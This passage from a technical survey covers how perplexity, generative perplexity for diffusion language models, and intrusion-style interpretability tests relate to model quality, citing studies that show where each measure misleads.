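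Such tuning can raise the loss on ordinary text because ordinary text contains many replies that people would not want from an assistant. Suppose that when someone asks a question online, 10% of replies answer it properly, 30% are jokes, 30% are complaints and 30% change the subject. A base model that matches these shares has the lowest possible perplexity, about 3.7 if each kind of reply counts as a single outcome. An assistant that answers properly 97% of the time and gives each of the others 1% has a perplexity of about 63 on the same replies:

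exp(−0.1 · log 0.97 − 0.9 · log 0.01) ≈ 63

Almost everyone with a question would prefer the assistant to the base model it was trained from. The assistant has worse perplexity because it no longer predicts what people write online, which its users don't want it to do.

Huang and colleagues left tuned models out of their study because these models are no longer general-purpose compressors. The base model's loss may still help in choosing which model to tune. Huang and colleagues cite evidence from 2023 that it predicts mathematical ability after tuning, although only for LLaMA models.

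Loss is a more natural measure for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tuned Qwen and Llama models on four sets of examples from business customers. They had revised each example until it passed an evaluation built with the customer, then used the same evaluation to judge the tuned models. Loss could predict quality more easily because the text the models learned to imitate already met the standard used to judge them.

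For a given model, set of examples and training method, lower loss on held-out examples was associated with better judged quality, with rank correlations ranging from fairly weak (−0.38) to strong (−0.88). This relationship did not carry over from one model family to the other. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that loss is a sound way to choose settings such as the learning rate within a single method. When they compared two training algorithms, the one with marginally lower loss did not produce better answers.

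### The tokens that matter in a long document

Many models can now process documents of tens of thousands of tokens or more, and developers have often cited low perplexity on long texts as evidence that a model uses the whole text. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* suggested that perplexity may instead mainly reflect how well a model uses nearby words.

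Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, traced the problem to averaging across all the words. They used a test in which a model must find a number in one line of a very long list. Most of the words in a correct answer repeat the question, so a model can predict them without finding the line. Perplexity on the number closely tracked accuracy, while perplexity on the other words barely did.

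Ordinary documents do not come with the important tokens marked, so Fang and colleagues used a strong model to find them:

1. Calculate the log probability of each token given all the text before it.
2. Calculate it again given only the previous 4,096 tokens.
3. Keep the token if the first figure is more than 2 higher than the second, which means that the distant text makes the token at least 7.4 times as probable.
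4. Discard it if the first figure is below −2, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.14. Such tokens are hard to predict even with the whole document.

Fang and colleagues' measure, LongPPL, is the tested model's perplexity on the remaining tokens. They calculated it on 50 government reports and compared it with scores on three long-document benchmarks. Lower perplexity should go with higher benchmark scores, so a good measure has a correlation close to −1.

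| Benchmark | Ordinary perplexity | LongPPL |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.31 | −0.86 |
| RULER | 0.33 | −0.84 |

The important tokens are rare. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) applied a similar method to 10,000 samples of government reports and selected 1.42% of tokens. Suppose model A gives these tokens a probability of 0.9 and model B gives them 0.1, but B's average loss on all the other tokens is 1.96 and A's is 2.00. B then has the better perplexity, 7.1 against 7.2, although it usually fails to use the earlier part of the document.

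Fang and colleagues also tested whether a model improves when its training loss gives extra weight to tokens that the distant text makes more probable. In one setting, accuracy at finding the right line rose from 24% with ordinary training to 46%. Most other gains were smaller, and a few scores did not improve, but the overall result supports their explanation.

LongPPL needs a capable model to select the tokens, and it stopped distinguishing good models from bad ones when each model selected its own. It is also designed for long documents. In a test on short chains of reasoning, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found that two versions of LongPPL had rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 with performance, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

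Ordinary perplexity can also predict performance on long documents when the models being compared are similar enough. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) describes an experiment in which Lu and colleagues used several methods to extend the length of text that one model, LLaMA2-7B, could process. The extended models' perplexity on government reports was significantly correlated with their scores on long-document tests, including LongBench and RULER. Models built from the same base probably differ less in how they predict ordinary words, so differences on the rare important tokens show up more clearly in the average.

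### A wrong copy with almost perfect perplexity

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved that averaging can hide an error almost completely when a model has to copy a string of zeros and ones. The proof covers decoder-only transformers, the design behind most large language models, with common kinds of position encoding.

If a model can reliably copy a particular string at any length, such as a string of zeros, it will still miscopy a very long version with one digit changed. The changed digit has so little influence on the model's predictions that the model outputs the original string. Only that digit is wrong, so the error's effect on the average loss shrinks as the string gets longer.

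For example, suppose the model copies 1,000 zeros and gives each correct digit a probability of 0.999. Its perplexity is 1.001. If the last digit of the input is a one, the model still predicts zero with a probability of 0.999, so it gives the correct digit only 0.001. The perplexity on this string is

exp(−(999 · log 0.999 + log 0.001)/1000) ≈ 1.008

This is nearly perfect, but the copy is wrong. If the string were a password or an account number, the copy would be useless.

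Veličković and colleagues also observed the effect in a small transformer and in Google's Gemma 3 4B. As the strings got longer, the models' perplexities on all zeros and on zeros ending in a 1 moved closer together, while the probability of copying the final 1 correctly fell sharply. The results for Gemma were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

The theorem shows that such strings exist, but not how common they are in practice. It also compares one model's perplexity on two strings, so it does not by itself show that choosing between two models by perplexity would favour the worse one.

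### Accuracy and confidence

A second argument by Veličković and colleagues does concern the choice between models, and it applies even to a single prediction. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and always gives its chosen answer the same probability, c. This is its confidence. If it is right a fraction a of the time, its log perplexity is

log perplexity = −a · log c − (1 − a) · log(1 − c)

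The first term comes from right answers and the second from wrong ones. A model that is 60% accurate with a confidence of 0.6 has a log perplexity of 0.67, while one that is 70% accurate with a confidence of 0.95 has a log perplexity of 0.93. Their perplexities are 1.96 and 2.55, so the less accurate model scores better. The more accurate model also scores worse than a model that always gives both answers a probability of one half, which has a perplexity of 2. With its confidence unchanged, it would need to be about 79% accurate to match the first model's perplexity.

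Too little confidence can also give a model a higher (worse) perplexity than a less accurate one. A model that is 90% accurate with a confidence of 0.6 has a perplexity of 1.74, while one that is 80% accurate with a confidence of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.65.

Whether this is a flaw depends on how people use the model. Someone who relies on the probabilities, for example to decide how much to bet, has good reason to avoid a model that is 95% confident but right only 70% of the time, while someone who sees only the answers would be better off with it. Lowering that model's confidence to 70% would not change its answers, but it would reduce its perplexity to 1.84, below that of the 60% accurate model.

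To see whether this happens in training, Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer on strings of up to 16 digits to tell whether each contained an odd or even number of ones, a property called parity. They saved a copy of the model every 100 steps for 5,000 steps, then tested the copies on new strings of the same lengths as in training and on strings of 128 digits.

On strings of familiar length, log perplexity had a correlation of −0.94 with the copies' F1 score, which here measures how often they were right. On longer strings the correlation was positive, so copies with worse perplexity tended to give more correct answers. The copy that was most accurate on the longer strings had one of the worst perplexities on them and was also among the most confident. All the copies came from one small model learning one artificial task, so the experiment cannot show how often this happens with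 large language models. It does show that, even among copies of a single model, perplexity can predict accuracy well on text like the training data but poorly on other text.

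## Scoring generated text by another model's perplexity, 2024 to 2026

The language models described so far generate text from left to right, so one pass over a text gives its exact perplexity. Diffusion language models generate text differently, and researchers usually can't calculate their perplexity exactly. Many papers instead report the perplexity that a second model assigns to the diffusion model's output. This number is easy to compute but also easy to lower without improving the text.

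### How a diffusion language model writes

During training, a masked diffusion model receives text with a random share of the words hidden and predicts the hidden words from the rest. To generate text, it starts with a row of blanks, predicts a word for every blank at once, keeps some of the predictions and repeats until no blanks are left. Uniform-state diffusion starts with random words instead of blanks and replaces them over several steps, so the model can revise a word it has already chosen.

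The main attraction of diffusion language models is speed, because they can choose many words in each step. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, report speeds of thousands of tokens per second and describe recent models from Inception, Google and NVIDIA. Google's model refines 256 tokens at a time. But a model draws the words in one step independently, so they may not fit together. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of "she sell", where either "she sells" or "they sell" would have been correct.

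### A bound instead of a likelihood

A masked diffusion model can fill in a text's words in many orders, and each order may give the text a different probability. If the model picks its blanks at random, the likelihood is the average of these probabilities over all orders. Even ten words have 3.6 million orders, so researchers sample some of them and average the log probabilities instead. The average of the logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average, so this gives a lower bound on the log likelihood and an upper bound on perplexity.

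Suppose the text is "New York". Filling it in from left to right, the model gives "New" a probability of 0.1 and then "York" 0.4, so the pair has a probability of 0.04. From right to left, it gives "York" 0.02 and then "New" 0.5, so the pair has a probability of 0.01. The likelihood is the average of the two, 0.025, so the perplexity is 6.3. Averaging their logarithms instead is equivalent to using a likelihood of 0.02, which gives a perplexity of 7.1.

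The bound would be exact if both orders gave the same probability, so the size of the error depends on the model. Uniform-state models have a different bound, because their intermediate steps contain random words instead of blanks. In *Generative Frontiers*, Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) point out that the gap between the bound and the likelihood generally can't be calculated, so a model with a better bound may have a worse likelihood.

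Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, 2026) concluded that perplexity is informative within one family of diffusion models but can mislead across families. Among the 1.7-billion-parameter models they trained, Duo, a uniform-state model, had worse validation perplexity than the masked and left-to-right models, but after fine-tuning it did better than both on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This disagreement may not come from using a bound on the likelihood, since perplexity and accuracy can also disagree when the likelihood is exact.

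For some models, perplexity can be computed exactly instead of bounded. Many masked models fill in blanks in an order set by a fixed rule, such as most confident prediction first, so only one order can produce a given text. *DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) replays that order, inserts the true words and adds up their log probabilities. If the model in the example always filled in blanks from left to right, its exact perplexity would be 5.0.

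This method lowered the perplexity of MDLM, a masked model, from 22.98 to 21.86 on held-out web text. A similar left-to-right model scored 17.54. An earlier study had estimated that masked models need about 16 times as much training computation as left-to-right models to reach the same loss. Using exact likelihoods, Turok and colleagues estimated about 9 times as much. The method doesn't work for models that choose blanks at random or revise their words.

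### Generative perplexity

Generative perplexity avoids the problem by using the probabilities of another model, the scorer, which is usually GPT-2 Large:

generative perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log r(xᵢ) )

The words x₁ to x_N come from the model under test, and r(xᵢ) is the probability the scorer assigns to the i-th word given the previous ones. The formula looks like the one for held-out perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts human text, but generative perplexity measures how well the scorer predicts the model's text.

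As described earlier, held-out perplexity combines the entropy of the test text, which is the same for every model, with the model's divergence from that text. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, split generative perplexity in the same way. With Q for the model under test and R for the scorer:

log generative perplexity = [H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)] / N

Here the entropy is that of the model being evaluated, so the model can improve its score by producing less varied text. A model gets the lowest possible perplexity by always writing the text to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability.

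The biased coin from earlier, which lands heads 70% of the time, is a simple example. If the scorer uses the coin's true odds, a generator that copies the coin perfectly has a generative perplexity of 1.84, while one that produces only heads gets a better score of 1.43. Similarly, GPT-2 Large gave its own repetitive greedy text a much lower perplexity than human text.

Lower perplexity scores still tend to go with higher perceived fluency, as *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) notes. To catch repetition, researchers often also report unigram entropy, the entropy of the word frequencies within a single text. A text that uses 200 different words equally often has a unigram entropy of log 200, or about 5.3. *RangeSWA* (2026) marks some results below 5 as low in diversity and also counts repeated four-word sequences.

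### A rounding error that improved the score

By 2024, several papers had reported that masked diffusion models could beat left-to-right models on generative perplexity if they used enough steps. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Masked Diffusion Models are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models*, traced this result to numerical precision.

The programs drew each word by adding a random number to the log probability of each candidate and picking the candidate with the highest total. They calculated the added number as −log(−log u), where u is a random value between 0 and 1. The largest 32-bit value of u below 1 is about 0.99999994, so the added number could not exceed about 16.6. With 64-bit precision, the limit is about 36.7.

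An improbable word is chosen only when its random number is large, so the lower cap on those numbers made rare words too rare. The programs also repeated the draw for each blank at every step, with the option of leaving it blank. Over thousands of steps, even a fairly common word had only a tiny chance of appearing at any one step, so the cap affected many words. The effect was similar to lowering the temperature.

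Zheng and colleagues generated eight texts with a 32-bit version of the program and eight with a 64-bit version. Average generative perplexity was 31 for the 32-bit version and 126 for the 64-bit version, and unigram entropy was 5.17 and 5.66. Adding the 32-bit limit to the 64-bit program reduced perplexity to 29, which confirmed that the limit had caused the low scores. In larger tests with the corrected program, masked models scored around 100, while comparable left-to-right models scored below 40.

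In the original programs, the score kept falling as the number of steps increased. It fell below 15 with about 50,000 steps, but one of the resulting texts was mostly the word "lane".

### Comparing curves instead of points

Much smaller changes in entropy can also affect a comparison. If the divergence from the scorer stays the same and entropy falls by 0.3 nats per token, generative perplexity falls by 26% (1 − exp(−0.3)). Pynadath and colleagues found that modest changes in temperature could reverse the ranking of three diffusion models, MDLM, Duo and CANDI, even though their unigram entropies did not suggest degenerate text.

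Their remedy is to generate text at many temperatures and plot each model's generative perplexity against its unigram entropy, so that readers can compare models at the same entropy. If one curve is lower everywhere, that model is better at every level of diversity. In their results, neither Duo nor CANDI was better throughout. Duo had the lowest perplexity at an entropy of about 5.4, which is typical of web text, while CANDI had the highest entropy at a perplexity of about 17.

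This is a clear improvement on comparing single points, which may reflect only the choice of temperature. But it assumes that unigram entropy ranks models in the same order as the true entropy of their output. Pynadath and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that unigram entropy approximates an upper limit on the true entropy per word. A model's true entropy can be far below that limit, though. For example, a program that always prints the same varied article has high unigram entropy but zero true entropy.

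Pynadath and colleagues also found that models trained for 50,000 steps had almost the same curves as models trained for a million. Small models may stop improving early, or the curves may miss improvements that a reader would notice. They leave both possibilities open.

### Word lists that beat trained models

Franca and Tong tested how far the score could be pushed by writing four simple programs that use only word and phrase counts:

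- Periodic goes through the 400 most common tokens in order and starts again when it reaches the end.
- Mirror draws half a text at random from the 5,000 most common tokens, according to their frequency, then repeats that half.
- Phrase bank joins common five-token phrases at random.
- Top-k draws every token independently from the 64 most common.

They compared the output with web text and twelve trained models. MAUVE compares a whole collection of generated texts with human texts.

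| Source of text | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17.1 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Plaid (diffusion) | 20.7 | 5.32 | 0.896 |
| Left-to-right model | 35.3 | 5.58 | 0.925 |
| MDLM (diffusion) | 110.5 | 5.64 | 0.827 |
| Periodic | 19.6 | 5.93 | 0.004 |
| Mirror | 40.8 | 5.20 | 0.006 |
| Phrase bank | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.010 |
| Top-k | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |

Periodic prints the same meaningless list every time, yet it has a lower generative perplexity than Plaid and the highest unigram entropy in the table. The texts are 1,024 tokens long, so more than half of each one repeats earlier tokens in the same order, which probably makes them easy for GPT-2 to predict. Shorter lists had even lower perplexities, and some scored between 4.7 and 7.1, well below human text, with unigram entropies in the same range as those of the trained models.

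Trained models can also reach lower perplexity while their text becomes less like human text. When Franca and Tong gave two diffusion models, CoBit-M and ELF-B, more steps, their generative perplexity fell below that of human text, but a measure of distance from human text got worse. CoBit-M's texts became more like one another, and ELF-B repeated more words within each text.

### What nine readers preferred

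Franca and Tong asked nine raters to compare the first 35 words of two texts and choose the more fluent and coherent one. They kept 300 comparisons, covering the twelve trained models and real web text, and converted them into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. They left out the four word-count programs because their output was obviously incoherent.

They also had four large language models stand in for human raters and compare full texts. These LLM judges varied widely in how well they agreed with people. Nemotron-3-Ultra's judgements had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings, while MiniMax-M3's had almost none. MiniMax-M3 chose no winner in 93% of comparisons, usually because it rated both texts as bad. The published ratings imply correlations of a little over 0.5 for DeepSeek and GPT-5.4 Nano.

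In the same published figures, generative perplexity had a rank correlation of about 0.66 with the human ratings, roughly as good as the best LLM judge. Most of the disagreement came from CoBit-M, which had the lowest generative perplexity of the twelve models but ranked ninth in the human ratings. Among trained models, generative perplexity also had a correlation of 0.90 with Nemotron's ratings. It therefore seems to be a fair guide to surface fluency when nobody has exploited it, but a misleading score for one model in twelve is enough to put the wrong model first.

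The human ratings are approximate. ELF-M and Plaid were both rated above real web text, which may be partly chance. ELF-M's rating implies that people would prefer it to real text about 60% of the time, but each source took part in fewer than 50 comparisons, and a percentage based on so few has a standard error of at least seven percentage points. Thirty-five words are also too few to show whether a text stays on its subject.

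Franca and Tong also measured whether a model leaves out kinds of text that people write, which these ratings miss. They fitted one compressor to human texts and another to a model's texts, then tested each on the other's texts. The human-text compressor needed only 0.05 extra bits per byte for ELF-M's texts, while ELF-M's compressor needed 0.18 for human texts. ELF-M, the model people liked best, thus seems to cover only part of the variety in human writing. These compressors use less than three characters of context, so the result concerns local patterns of spelling and wording.

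### A 4.6-fold lead with no gain in quality

In *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (September 2026), Amin, Yin and Khanna compared MDLM with DiDi-Instruct, a newer model designed to write in fewer steps. They gave an LLM judge eight texts at a time from the same model. The judge rated each text for quality and sorted the group by content, which produced separate scores out of 10 for quality and diversity.

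| Steps | MDLM's perplexity divided by DiDi-Instruct's | MDLM's lead in quality | MDLM's lead in diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4.58 | 0.00 | 2.61 |
| 64 | 3.78 | 0.20 | 2.76 |
| 256 | 3.49 | 1.50 | 2.11 |
| 1,024 | 3.31 | 0.77 | 2.61 |

With 16 steps, DiDi-Instruct's generative perplexity was 4.6 times lower than MDLM's, but the judge rated the two models equal in quality and MDLM more diverse. DiDi-Instruct still had lower perplexity when a newer model, Qwen3-8B, replaced GPT-2 Large as the scorer. Amin and colleagues noticed that DiDi-Instruct often repeated passages of sensible sentences, which are easy to predict but can still contain many different words.

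A language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the texts, and no human panel rated them. LLM judges have biases, which a later section discusses. The sample was also only 40 texts per model at each setting, so the smaller differences in quality may be noise. The result is good evidence that two automatic measures can disagree sharply, but weaker evidence about what people would prefer.

In the same study, lower generative perplexity sometimes accompanied better text. When Amin and colleagues ran MDLM for 64 steps, using a temperature of 0.9 and 32-bit precision reduced its perplexity from 155 to 41. The judge's quality score rose from 4.69 to 5.00 and its diversity score from 8.28 to 8.79, although unigram entropy fell. Four other LLM judges also gave text generated with these settings higher quality scores at every number of steps. The rounding error that made earlier comparisons unfair can therefore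 be useful when it is chosen deliberately.

A lower temperature can help because the model draws several words at once. Suppose "New York" should appear 80% of the time and "Los Angeles" 20%. If the model draws both words independently in the same step, it produces a real city only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and otherwise writes "New Angeles" or "Los York". A temperature of 0.5 raises the share of real cities to 89%, but "Los Angeles" falls from 4% to 0.3%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the user needs the less common answer.

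Amin and colleagues also proved that adding a second score, such as unigram entropy, doesn't solve the problem of collapse if both scores are averages over single texts. A generator that alternates between two well-chosen texts can match the best trade-off between any two such scores. The proof also applies to human ratings of single texts, so a better judge can't solve the problem without comparing texts with one another.

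Held-out likelihood doesn't have this weakness. Turok and colleagues compared three rules for choosing which blanks to fill, with another LLM, Claude Sonnet 5, as the judge. Exact held-out perplexity agreed with the judge in all 14 comparisons that had a clear winner, MAUVE in 12 and generative perplexity in 8. Generative perplexity's errors all came from a 110-million-parameter model, where the most repetitive text scored best. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it agreed with the judge in all seven cases. The test did not vary the temperature, though, and lowering it made MDLM's predictions of held-out text worse even as the judged quality of its writing improved.

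### Papers that surprise a language model

Higher perplexity may be a good sign when the text being scored was written by people. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, calculated the perplexity of paper abstracts using language models trained before the papers appeared. Among 8,005 conference papers with public reviews, those with higher-perplexity abstracts received slightly better average ratings and were more likely to receive extremely high ones. Reviewers also tended to disagree more about these papers, although the difference in ratings was significant with only two of the four language models.

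The link with average ratings was very weak. The lowest correlation among the language models was 0.03, which accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in ratings. In the humanities, Zhang and Evans found the opposite pattern: the least surprising work was the most celebrated and cited. Reviewers also judged whole papers, and an abstract may have high perplexity because its subject has unusual vocabulary. The finding means that a lower score is not always better, even for competently written text, but it gives no reason to prefer improbable prose.

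### What to report

A comparison of diffusion models should cover a range of temperatures and step counts, and state the scoring model and numerical precision. Readers can't tell from a single generative perplexity whether a low score is due to a better model or a lower temperature. If the model fills its blanks by a fixed rule, its exact held-out likelihood is also worth reporting.

Evaluators need at least two measures of diversity, one within each text and one across texts. For the second, Franca and Tong recommend position-wise entropy, which measures how much the first word varies from text to text, then the second word, and so on. It is zero for Periodic. But Mirror can pass both kinds of test, so they also recommend comparing the whole collection with human text, using several measures that represent text in different ways. Running a few generators of meaningless text through the same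 evaluation is an easy check, because any measure of quality should rank them last.

An LLM judge can rate far more text than people can, but researchers should first check it against people on the same kind of text. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, did this for models they had steered towards particular topics. They scored about 1,200 texts themselves without knowing which method had produced each one, and agreed with the judge on fluency with a kappa of 0.62. They found that the share of different words in a text tracked the judge's fluency scores more closely than perplexity did.

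The human check has to be large enough to detect the difference of interest. If people prefer one model's texts 55% of the time, the check needs about 400 independent comparisons of the two models to put that result two standard errors from an even split.

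## Intrusion tests run by language models and applied inside neural networks

Chang and colleagues designed word intrusion for topics, but it works for anything that sorts words, images or passages into groups. Since 2012, researchers have used it to test whether people can understand the parts of word embeddings, image models and large language models. They have also given the tests to language models instead of people. On some of these tasks, the best language models' answers match people's about as well as one person's answers match the rest of the group's, but a model can get the same score as people while getting different questions right.

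### Word embeddings

Each position in a word embedding's list of numbers is called a dimension. In an ordinary embedding, the words with the highest values on a dimension often have little in common. In 2012, Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell used an embedding in which no value is negative and most are zero, so each dimension applies to relatively few words. They tested the dimensions as Chang and colleagues had tested topics, by adding an intruder to each dimension's top words. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) notes that this test is expensive because people must judge every dimension separately.

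*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015) describes a similar test of ordinary embeddings and longer, sparse versions of them, in which most values are zero. One question was "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", where "identity" is the intruder. Three judges answered questions about 25 dimensions from each kind of embedding. They did better on the sparse versions, and their agreement rose from 57% to 71%. But the test used the dimensions whose values varied most across the vocabulary, so it is weak evidence about a typical dimension.

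Random sampling avoids this problem but needs more answers. For *SPINE* (2017), a neural method of making embeddings sparse, researchers tested two sparse methods, each applied to two ordinary embeddings. They drew 300 of the 1,000 dimensions at random in each case, which made 1,200 questions for workers on Mechanical Turk. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) let people give each word one of three marks instead of choosing a single intruder. This can distinguish a person who hesitates between two words from one who sees no connection among any of them.

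DistRatio is an automatic version of the test that needs no human judge. *Interpretable Neural Embeddings with Sparse Self-Representation* (2023) describes it as the average distance between the intruder and a dimension's top five words, divided by the average distance among those top words. If these distances are 1.5 and 0.5, the ratio is 3, and a higher ratio counts as more interpretable. DistRatio is much cheaper than paying people to judge, but it only works if words close together in the embedding also seem related to a reader, which the original test was partly meant to find out.

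### Image models

People can take a similar test on a unit of an image model. A unit is a single neuron or a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern. People see images that strongly activate the unit, then choose which of two new images also strongly activates it. Random guessing is correct 50% of the time.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) used this kind of experiment to test whether progress in computer vision had made models easier to understand. They found that larger models, more training data, and changes in architecture or training method did not make the units easier to interpret. They concluded that interpretability does not automatically improve with performance, so developers have to design for it.

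This resembles the weak claim from 2009 that a model can improve on its usual score without becoming easier to understand, but it applies only to individual units. If a model represents "dog" through a pattern across hundreds of units, each unit may look meaningless on its own.

### Language models as raters of topics

Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT the word intrusion and rating tasks. They used the 300 topics from the 2021 study by Hoyle and colleagues, who had collected 15 ratings and 26 intrusion answers for each topic.

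People and ChatGPT succeeded on different topics, even though they found almost the same share of the intruders (71.2% and 72.2%). If people find the intruder 90% of the time in one topic and 50% in another, and a language model does the reverse, both average 70%, but a developer who relied on the model's results would keep the wrong topic. The table gives the rank correlations with human judgements of single topics.

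| Task | NPMI | C_v | ChatGPT | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word intrusion | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Rating | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

ChatGPT was no better than the older coherence scores at predicting which intruders people would find, but it was clearly better at predicting people's ratings. The comparison favours the coherence scores, because Stammbach and colleagues computed them with the settings that had best matched human judgements.

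They also tested whether ChatGPT could help choose the number of topics. They trained 20 LDA models, with between 20 and 400 topics, on summaries of US bills that people had already sorted into 21 subjects. When ChatGPT rated the topics' words, its ratings favoured 100 topics and did not track how well each model's topics matched the subjects. They then had ChatGPT label each topic's top documents, and scored the models by the share of documents with the same label. Both this score and the match with the subjects were best at 20 topics. They had used this collection to find a suitable prompt, but the labels also tracked the human categories in a second collection, from Wikipedia. Apparently, a language model that sees only a topic's words can rate them sensibly and still be little help in choosing a topic model.

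Ratings can also be too coarse. Hingmire and colleagues used the same rating method on topics they had shown to people. The language model gave equal ratings to a topic about logic and one about neural networks, but people found the neural networks topic easier to interpret on every question. The model also rated all four topics from another collection "very related", although people understood them differently.

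Different language models also apply different standards. In *Bridging the Evaluation Gap*, Tan and D'Souza (2025) asked three of them to list every word that didn't fit a topic. One topic contained "interested", "book", "advance", "fax", "printer", "print", "email", "address", "mail" and "mailing". Mistral listed only "fax", Qwen listed "fax" and "advance", and Llama listed "fax", "printer" and "print". Llama gave BERTopic's topics the highest coherence ratings of any topic model's, but with 50 topics it also found the largest number of unsuitable words in them.

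As a check, the researchers added an unrelated word such as "Shakespeare" to 100 topics of ten words each. The language models listed the added word between 77% and 93% of the time, and Qwen did best on both collections. But an answer counted as correct even if it included other words, and Qwen listed about two words per topic while Mistral averaged less than one. Two words picked at random from the eleven would include the added word 18% of the time, so some of Qwen's lead may come from listing more words.

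A similar check on synonyms went worse. Mistral found the added synonym only 37% of the time in one collection and 29% in the other. It also reported that "client" duplicated "customer" in a list that did not contain "customer". Tan and D'Souza did not collect human ratings, so their results show that the choice of language model matters but not which of the three best matches human judgement.

### Sorting documents

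Most of these tests use only a topic's words. Topic intrusion, which also involves documents, has had less attention. *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation* (2017) reports a topic intrusion test that people took on 100 documents from each of two collections, using five topic models. LDA did best on the news collection when the models were scored by the share of people who found the intruder, instead of by topic log odds.

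Hoyle, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2025), in *ProxAnn*, designed a test that is closer to how social scientists use topics. They usually read some documents, decide what category these belong to and then apply the category to other documents. The test has three steps:

1. A person reads seven documents and 15 keywords from one topic and writes a label for it.
2. The person sees seven more documents, to which the topic model gives a range of weights, and rates from 1 to 5 how well each one fits the label.
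3. The person ranks the same seven documents by how well they represent the category.

The topic scores well if the person's ratings or ranks agree with the model's weights. If a topic appears to be about healthcare, for example, a bill on organ transplants should have a higher weight than one on meat inspection. Unlike word intrusion, the test can show that a topic's documents don't fit it even when its list of words is clear.

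At least four people took the test for each of 48 topics. The topics came from LDA, from a newer neural topic model and from BERTopic, all fitted to Wikipedia articles and US bills. On Wikipedia, people's judgements followed LDA's weights most closely and BERTopic's least, and for several BERTopic topics the relationship was negative. BERTopic had ranked first among six models when philosophy students looked for intruding words, but the two studies used different texts, and its ranking may also depend on the task. BERTopic assigns each document to a single group, so it can miss other documents that suit a topic.

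The researchers then had six language models do the same steps. They measured how often a model's answers were at least as close to the other people's answers as a randomly chosen person's were. GPT-4o mini's answers were that close 56% to 71% of the time, depending on the collection and the step. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, usually did much worse.

This is a good result, but the standard is lower when people disagree. A language model can be as good as one person and still predict poorly what people in general would say. In the rating step, GPT-4o mini's figure was 56% on Wikipedia, where people agreed fairly well, and 65% on the bills, where they agreed much less.

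The ranking of topics shows this more clearly. The table gives the correlation (Kendall's tau, where 0 means no relationship) between each method's ranking of the topics and the ranking from people's answers. The last row shows how well one person agrees with the others.

| Method | Rating step, Wikipedia | Rating step, bills | Ranking step, Wikipedia | Ranking step, bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
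| NPMI | −0.15 | 0.01 | −0.18 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| One person | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

NPMI was useless here. The two language models did about as well as a single person, but a single person did not do very well, especially on the bills. With only 24 topics per collection, most differences between the language models are within the margin of error.

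Using several human raters has another advantage over using a language model as a single rater. When people label a topic differently, their disagreement is a sign that the topic is too broad or mixes several subjects. Hoyle and colleagues acknowledge that their method stands in for one person and does not yet model this disagreement.

### Features inside language models

A sparse autoencoder represents the numbers a neural network computes internally as a combination of a few features from a very large set, then approximately reconstructs the original numbers from those features. Researchers hope each feature will represent one recognisable concept, whereas a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

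A language model can have millions of features, far too many for people to check. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) had one language model read 40 passages that activate a feature and explain what they have in common. Another model then used the explanation in two tests. In the first, it predicted which new passages would activate the feature. In the second, it predicted whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. People also rated how well 81 explanations fitted particular passages, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.59 with scores on the first test and 0.69 with scores on the second.

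A low score on these tests can mean that the feature has no clear meaning or that the explanation was bad. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoided this ambiguity by returning to the 2009 design. Each question shows five short passages. Four activate the feature and have the relevant words highlighted. The fifth activates a different feature instead, and random words in it are highlighted so that the highlighting doesn't give it away.

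Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model. They found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 78% of the time when the passages activated the feature most strongly. They were right more than 80% of the time for a third of the features, and less than 30% of the time for one in seven. These figures may be a little high for people in general, since both study such features professionally.

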